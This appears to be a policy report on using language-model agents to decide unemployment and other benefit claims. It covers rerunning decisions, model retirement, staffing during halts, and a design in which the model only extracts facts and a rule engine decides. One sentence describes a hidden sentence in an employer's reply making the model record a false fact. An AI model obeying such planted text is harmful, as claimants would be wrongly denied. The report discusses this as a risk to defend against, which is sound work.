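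A different description of Feynman's birthplace is harmless, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that a few different tokens can lead an agent to make a different tool call. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a small reasoning model's accuracy also varied by up to 9%, depending on the batch size and the number and type of chips. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes the problem.

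Engineers can prevent it by making the chips add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, open-source software for running models.

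An agency that runs a downloadable model on its own servers, as Colorado's labour department did in its trial, could therefore get exact reruns. It would have to archive the model and the software and keep the same type of chip, because changing the software or the type of chip can alter the results. An agency that rents a model cannot see or control which other requests are batched with its own.

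### When the supplier retires the version

A rented model is also available only for a limited time. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI stops accepting requests to a model through its standard API after the model's shutdown date. *Deprecation notice* lists several OpenAI model versions dated 11 March 2025 that were due to shut down on 23 July 2026, about 16 months later.

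Disputes over benefits can last much longer than that. MiDAS began making fraud findings in October 2013. If it had relied on a language model released that month with a 16-month life, the supplier would have retired the model in February 2015. Nobody could have rerun any of the decisions when Patti Jo Cahoo received her bill in May 2015, or when staff discovered the wider problem that summer.

The notice period gives an agency time to rerun every case under appeal and store the results, but not to rerun the cases that nobody has challenged yet. To cover those, the agency could run every claim several times when first deciding it, which would also help catch erratic mistakes. It could also try to negotiate continued access to the old version, or choose a downloadable model and keep a copy.

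### How far replay can meet Oklahoma's rule

A good log lets an outsider reconstruct what an agent read, wrote and did, even after the model is gone. The outsider can also evaluate the decision by deciding the case again under the law. Replay is harder, and Oklahoma's standard does not define it. An agency that rents its model can't promise replay if that means producing the same output again. If it only means running the same inputs again, the agency can comply until the supplier retires the version.

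Many imperfect reruns may be more useful than one exact rerun. Suppose an agent refused the warehouse worker, and the agency runs her recorded file 100 more times. If 97 runs refuse her, the agent probably treats similar files the same way, and staff should look for them. If only three do, she was unlucky, and similar claimants are probably safer. An exact rerun would confirm that the log was complete, but it would not show which of these was true.

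Oklahoma also bars agents from approving benefits independently, so an official's approval will often be part of the consequential action. Nobody can replay that official's thinking, but the log must record the approval. If it also recorded which documents the official opened, and for how long, an outsider could better judge whether the review was real.

A caseworker can answer questions at a hearing about what they were thinking when they decided a case, which a language model cannot reliably do. This is one reason to ask for a replay of an agent's decision, even though nobody can replay a caseworker's. A full log of what the agent read is still more than most claimants get when a person decides their case.

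### Who takes the queue

While staff look for past errors, the 1,000 claims a week that the agent handled still need decisions. If each takes an hour, that is work for about 27 full-time caseworkers. An agency that can spare only ten would decide 370, and the queue would grow by 630 a week.

Reopening old files would take those ten away from new claims, so the order of work matters. An hour spent on a new claim gives one person an answer. Checking the judge's flags takes 50 minutes for each wrong decision corrected, so it can reasonably take some staff time from new claims, especially where the agency refused someone. Checking the unflagged files takes 38 hours per error, so they should wait until the queue is under control.

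An agency can also run short of staff when someone outside it forces its agent to stop, even if the agent is working properly. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees, so Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day.

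No agency appears to have reported any effect on casework. The models had launched only three days before the order (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), so few agencies can have come to depend on them. The known disruption in government was in intelligence work. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that parts of the National Security Agency had lost Mythos 5, though the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. If the order had stopped a model that an agency used for 1,000 claims a week, 19 days with ten caseworkers handling the claims instead would have left about 1,700 people waiting.

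An earlier order affected more civilian agencies. In February 2026, after a dispute over military uses of Claude, President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI immediately and gave the Pentagon six months, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Departments of State, Treasury, and Health and Human Services told staff to switch. FedScoop reported that NASA and the Office of Personnel Management had also stopped or planned to. The State Department moved its internal chatbot to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, according to The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup*.

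The two orders called for different backups. In June, Anthropic's other models kept working, so a customer could fall back on an earlier version of Claude. In February, a federal agency needed another supplier. Staff can tolerate a weaker chatbot for a while, but a benefits agent running on an unfamiliar model is a new system with an unknown error rate. An agency that wants to switch within days should already have tested the backup on its own closed cases and should start it under a low cap. While the cap is low, people have to decide most of the claims.

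### Keeping staff in practice

Canada's guide warns that handing decisions to agents can erode staff's knowledge and skills, leaving them less practised at core tasks and slower to notice when something is wrong. It doesn't measure how fast this happens. It recommends that human experts occasionally do the agent's work by hand and compare the results, which can show whether the people or the agent need retraining.

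The example agency could do this with fairly little staff time. If each of the 27 caseworkers it would need during a halt decided two random claims a week without seeing the agent's result, the work would take 54 hours a week, or about one and a half full-time jobs. Whether two claims a week is enough practice is unknown. But in four weeks the agency would have 216 claims decided by both the agent and a caseworker, about as many as an audit needs to detect a rise in the error rate from 4% to 8%.

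The larger expense is keeping 27 trained people on the payroll. They could spend the rest of their time on appeals, complex claims or checking the agent's drafts, and put some of that work aside during a halt. If the agency has cut those jobs to pay for the agent, stopping it will leave claimants with nobody to decide their cases, and managers will be reluctant to stop it.

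## Letting the model read and a rule engine decide

A language-model agent that handles a claim alone works out what happened and applies the law to those facts. An agency can give the model only the first task. The model then turns letters, forms and payslips into recorded facts, ordinary software checks them, and a rule engine decides the case. Computer scientists call such combinations *neuro-symbolic*. They make how the law is applied repeatable again, but a wrong fact can still produce a wrong decision.

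### One claim through the split design

The warehouse worker entered "quit" on her form and explained her training course in a letter. The agency gives the model a fixed list of fields to fill in from her documents, and the model notes the page where it found each answer. The model has no tools for sending emails or changing the claim. Software tests each field before the rule engine can use it.

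| Recorded fact | Where the model finds it | Fixed check |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for leaving | Claimant's letter | Does it fit the code on the form and the employer's reply? |
| Last day at work | Employer's reply | Does it match the claimant's date and fall before the claim? |
| Name of the course | Claimant's letter | Is exactly this name on the approved list? |

Her wages come straight from the state's database, so the model plays no part in them.

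The course name in her letter is close to one on the approved list but not identical, so that check fails and the claim goes to a caseworker. An agent working alone might have accepted the near match. Once the caseworker has confirmed the course and recorded its official name, the rule engine applies the written conditions on wages, quitting and approved training. It uses only the recorded facts, never the letter. (The SNAP Policy Navigator divides the work the other way round, with the model explaining the rules and the caseworker supplying the facts.)

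### Which controls work again

Testers can again write a test case for every branch of the rules, and staff can again correct a faulty rule and rerun it on the stored facts. The rerun doesn't need the language model, so it works even after the supplier has retired the version that read the documents. It fails only if the corrected rule needs a fact that nobody recorded, and then somebody has to go back to the files.

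Audits also get faster. An auditor can compare each recorded fact with the page it came from, and separately check that the engine applied its rules correctly. If each fact takes a minute to check, a claim with 12 facts takes 12 minutes instead of the hour needed to decide it from scratch, so the same staff could check five times as many files.

The fixed checks also provide a fast signal for a halt trigger. An agency that handles 1,000 claims a week and checks twelve facts in each runs 12,000 checks a week. A rise in the failure rate from its normal 5% to 6% would be about five standard deviations if failures were independent. Failures in the same claim tend to occur together, so the rate varies more from week to week, but the agency doesn't have to wait months for appeals to reveal a problem.

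The split design keeps the weaknesses of rule engines, though. It would not have stopped Robodebt, whose rule was itself unlawful, so auditors still need to decide some cases from scratch.

Most of the problems with language models remain when the model only reads. It may extract different facts from the same letter on another run, and the supplier may change the model. A hidden sentence in an employer's reply could still make the model record that someone left voluntarily, although it could not make the model close the claim. Errors repeated across many claims are somewhat easier to trace. If the model has been recording delivery drivers' irregular earnings as steady monthly income, the agency can search for claims with that entry and reread those files.

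### How reading errors add up

Suppose a decision depends on twelve facts, and the model reads each one correctly 99% of the time. If errors are independent, the share of cases with at least one wrong fact is:

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11.4%

An agency that handles 1,000 claims a week would have about 114 with a wrong input. To cut that to 10 claims, or 1%, the model would have to read each fact correctly 99.92% of the time.

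Assuming that the errors are independent gives close to the highest possible share of cases with an error. If the twelve errors never fell in the same case, 12% of cases would have one. If they always came together, perhaps because a bad scan spoiled the whole file, only 1% of cases would have errors, but every fact in those cases would be wrong. Some wrong facts also make no difference. Misreading a wage total by $300 does not affect eligibility if the claimant earned far more than the minimum, though it may change the weekly payment.

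The fixed checks help most where a fact appears in two places. If the model misreads $1,580 on a payslip as $1,850, the figure probably won't match the employer's wage report, so the misreading causes a false alarm instead of passing a wrong figure to the rule engine. If checks catch nine misreadings in ten, only about 1.2% of cases will reach the rule engine with a wrong fact, and about 10% will go to a caseworker. The model should not see the second figure while it reads the first, because it might copy that figure instead of reading the document. A fact that appears in only one document can't be checked this way.

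Current models can get most single fields right and still make errors in many cases. DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University, has agents complete 55 invented US federal tax returns without a rule engine. The agents must notice what information is missing and ask a simulated taxpayer for it. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on key fields, at 91.9%. But the best model on whole returns, Claude Opus 5.5, got every key field right on only 64.0% of them.

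If errors were independent, 91.9% accuracy would give 64% perfect returns only with about five key fields per return. Returns probably have many more, so the errors must be clustered. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average. An agency could use such a pattern to decide which claims its staff should check.

Fable 5.1 also reached the correct final result on 81.8% of returns, so at least 18% of its returns had the right result despite a wrong key field. An audit that checked only final results would have passed those returns. These agents both gathered the facts and applied the tax rules, so a rule engine would remove some of their errors.

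### Portugal's home-improvement claims

Portugal has used language models on a large scale for the reading half of the split design. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme that repays residents for energy-saving work such as new windows or solar panels. The programme received about 80,000 applications with an average of 11 documents each, and reviewers had to verify more than 80 items per application.

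GPT-4o read the documents and filled in fields such as the buyer's name and the invoice total. The system then compared these with the applicant's entries, but people still made every decision. The system marked matches as needing no check and sent reviewers any mismatches, such as a €1,254 invoice that the applicant had entered as €1,323. About 10% of documents were in file types it could not handle, and it flagged those for reviewers to check by hand.

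The researchers evaluated about 7,000 fields from 200 applications, or 35 per application. On average, 76% of the checks needed no human, which left about eight per application for a reviewer. The output was accurate for 88% of fields, so an average application contained about four errors. Marques and colleagues sorted these into four types:

| Type | What went wrong | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
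| Minor error | A misspelling, wrong capital letter or false alert that a reviewer recognises at once | A few seconds' work |
| False positive | The system missed a real error | A decision based on a wrong fact |
| False negative | The system flagged an error that was not there | Extra work and a longer wait |
| Reading error | The model could not read or process the file properly | A missing or wrong fact |

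(A "false positive" more often means a false alarm, but here it means a bad field that passed.)

False positives and reading errors were rare, and most of the other errors were minor or easy to spot. But with 35 fields per application, even a 0.5% false positive rate per field would put at least one false positive in about 16% of applications, assuming independent errors. The project team prioritized reducing false negatives because these create work for reviewers. An agency whose rule engine acts on the facts without a reviewer should worry more about false positives.

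Reviewers' productivity rose by about 20% after the system arrived, and the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%. Both are comparisons with an earlier period, like Colorado's comparison with its old files, so the changes may be partly due to more experienced reviewers or easier applications.

Reading an application cost about €0.09, or roughly €7,200 for all 80,000. At that price, an agency could afford to have the model read every application several times to catch mistakes it makes on some readings but not others.

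### Writing the rules with a language model

Someone also has to write the rules, which can be a huge job. Magesh and colleagues note that the labour and employment section of Colorado's statutes is nearly 400,000 words long. Supporters of *rules as code* want governments to publish official versions of laws and policies that computers can run. A language model might speed up the work of turning legal text into code, and its mistakes there would be easier to control than mistakes in individual cases, because staff could test the code before using it to decide any.

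Georgetown University's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute tried this in 2024 and early 2025 with GPT-4o, now an old model. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes how the researchers gave the model a template of SNAP rules to fill in for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Without the state manuals, it got none of the income and asset limits right. When software retrieved relevant passages from the manuals, the model filled in nearly every rule correctly. It got Georgia's certification period (how long a household can receive benefits before renewing) wrong because the relevant passage was missing from the collection the software searched.

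The researchers got worse results when they asked GPT-4o to write working code for Georgia's rules on which SNAP applicants must register for work. A simple prompt produced code that ran but gave incorrect results, and a detailed prompt produced code that was partly correct. When they had the model summarise the policy, outline the logic and then write the code, the code did not run. They also found it hard to tell whether an error came from misunderstanding the policy or from bad programming. They suggest making the model give a reference for each rule, so that a person can compare the two.

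More recent work gets much better results by testing small pieces of the code. Han, Takashima and Wei (2026), in *Law And Order*, had language models turn US tax forms and instructions into programs. The most advanced model reached 66% accuracy on its own. The researchers then checked each cell of a form against tax returns that people had written, and had the model repair the cells that failed. The repaired programs got every cell right on 51 returns held back for testing.

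Benefit manuals may be harder to turn into code than tax forms, which are already close to a list of calculations. The method also needs correct answers to test against. An agency could use its old decisions, but that might build old mistakes into the new rules. Records from outside the agency are safer. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) uses such records to test Korean rules on which firms count as small or medium-sized, with particular attention to transitional provisions, which determine whether an old or a new rule applies on a given date. These provisions matter for benefits too, because code can state a benefit limit correctly and still apply it to claims from the wrong month.

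A faulty program can also pass a test. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines one that calculates tax for a married couple with a taxable income of $42,876. The correct tax is $7,208. For three tax brackets, the program checked only the upper income limit, so the couple also fell into two higher brackets and the program could derive two other amounts as well as the correct one. It passed because the test checked only whether $7,208 followed from the rules. Testers should therefore ask for every answer a program can give.

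TaxLab's answer key is a good model for agencies. It is a program of 3,142 rules, each filling in one field and citing its official source. An accountant checked every rule against that source. When a result is wrong, the program can show which rules and facts led to it.

### Whether better models make the engine unnecessary

Language models have improved quickly at applying rules on their own. In July 2025, *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee et al., 2025) reported that the best models calculated fewer than a third of simplified US federal tax returns correctly. In June 2026, the best score on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a set of questions about SNAP, was 71.7%. Vals AI has since archived that version because scores had levelled off near the highest it could measure. An agency might reasonably ask whether to build a rule engine that the next model could make redundant.

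Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, compared the two approaches directly. They gave models tax cases and the relevant law, and had them either answer directly or translate the facts for a rule engine whose rules people had written. They also changed the figures in the cases and the law, since models might have memorised answers to the original questions, which had been public for years. These are the percentages that Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest models in the comparison, got right:

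| Task | Answering directly | Feeding the rule engine |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions with arithmetic | 99 | 98 |
| The same, with figures changed in both cases and law | 75 | 98 |
| Calculating the tax owed | 81 | 88 |
| The same, with figures changed in both cases and law | 73 | 81 |
| Yes-or-no questions without arithmetic | 92 | 80 |

The engine made the biggest difference after the figures changed. This matters for benefits because agencies usually update income limits and payment amounts every year. Some of the drop for direct answers may instead have happened because the altered questions used false amounts within about 5% of the correct ones, which are hard to spot without an exact calculation. The model did better alone in the last row, where the questions needed no arithmetic and translating them into fixed facts lost more than the engine gained.

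Exceptions to exceptions are another weak point. For example, quitting a job normally rules out benefits unless the claimant left for training, but that exception fails if the course is not approved. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports tests of models on such rules. Simpson, Kozak and Doake, who wrote it, work for Aethis, which makes a rule engine for this purpose. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. When the seven failed cases were run ten more times each, the model got every run wrong. Every error rejected an applicant who qualified. A prompt that warned about the problem reduced the wrongful rejections to four but added 20 wrongful approvals.

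By April, the model got most of those cases right under the same name, with no announced change of version. An agency relying on the March test would not have known that its system had changed. The company's rule engine matched the expected answer in all 225 of the study's cases, but the expected answers came from the same formal rules. More usefully, its results stay the same until somebody edits the rules.

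### Questions that need judgement

The main objection to the split design is that some legal questions cannot be reduced to recorded facts. For example, someone who quits a job can often still get unemployment benefits if they had "good cause". Magesh and colleagues describe a claimant who mentions in passing that staffing and safety at work worried them. Whether that amounts to good cause may depend on how serious the danger was, whether the claimant complained, and how the employer responded, and no list of fields can cover every combination in advance.

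An agency could add a field for good cause and let the model enter yes or no. The rule engine would then treat the entry like a date or a wage total, although the model had in effect decided the claim. MiDAS had a similar flaw, because it turned answers to a multiple-choice questionnaire into findings of intent. The engine would apply the entry consistently, but this would not improve the judgement behind it.

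The facts may also be missing from the file. In the Colorado trial, which used claims from people who had quit, adjudicators chose to ask follow-up questions in 87% of cases. A model that only reads documents cannot record the answers to those questions because they are not yet in the file.

One reply is to send such claims to caseworkers. The rule engine can help identify them if the agency runs each claim twice, once assuming the claimant had good cause to leave and once assuming they didn't. If the claimant earned too little to qualify, the engine refuses the claim both times, and nobody has to settle why they left. If the results differ, a caseworker decides. An undisputed layoff needs little or no fact-finding, so the engine could handle many of those claims alone.

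Routing cases to people can take a lot of staff time. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) let a system decline to answer when its translation of a tax case failed a check. According to Kordjamshidi and colleagues' summary, GPT-5 answering directly got 76% of calculations right and 24% wrong. With a rule engine and permission to decline, it got 50% right and 2% wrong, and left 48% for people. That is far safer, but staff would have to handle almost half the cases. Later models translate cases more reliably, so the share left for people should now be lower for tax. It may stay high for cases involving people who quit their jobs, because the difficulty there is often judgement or missing evidence.

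Another reply is to have the model cite evidence for narrower findings. It could record that the claimant reported a broken guard rail on 3 May, and quote the sentence from the email, rather than decide whether there was good cause. Software can catch invented quotations by checking that the sentence appears in the file, but it can't confirm that the sentence supports the finding or that the next email doesn't contradict it. Citations can also make people trust wrong advice more, as the trial with physicians suggested. The model should therefore list the evidence on each side, and the caseworker should open the documents before deciding.

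People are not consistent judges either. Magesh and colleagues cite research suggesting that the outcome of a claim may depend more on which adjudicator handles it than on the facts. An agency could use the model's evidence list to make sure every adjudicator considers the same points, while a named person still enters the finding on good cause and writes the reasons. The rule engine can then apply its rules to that finding and the other facts. If an appeal judge rejects the finding, staff can change that one entry and rerun the claim.
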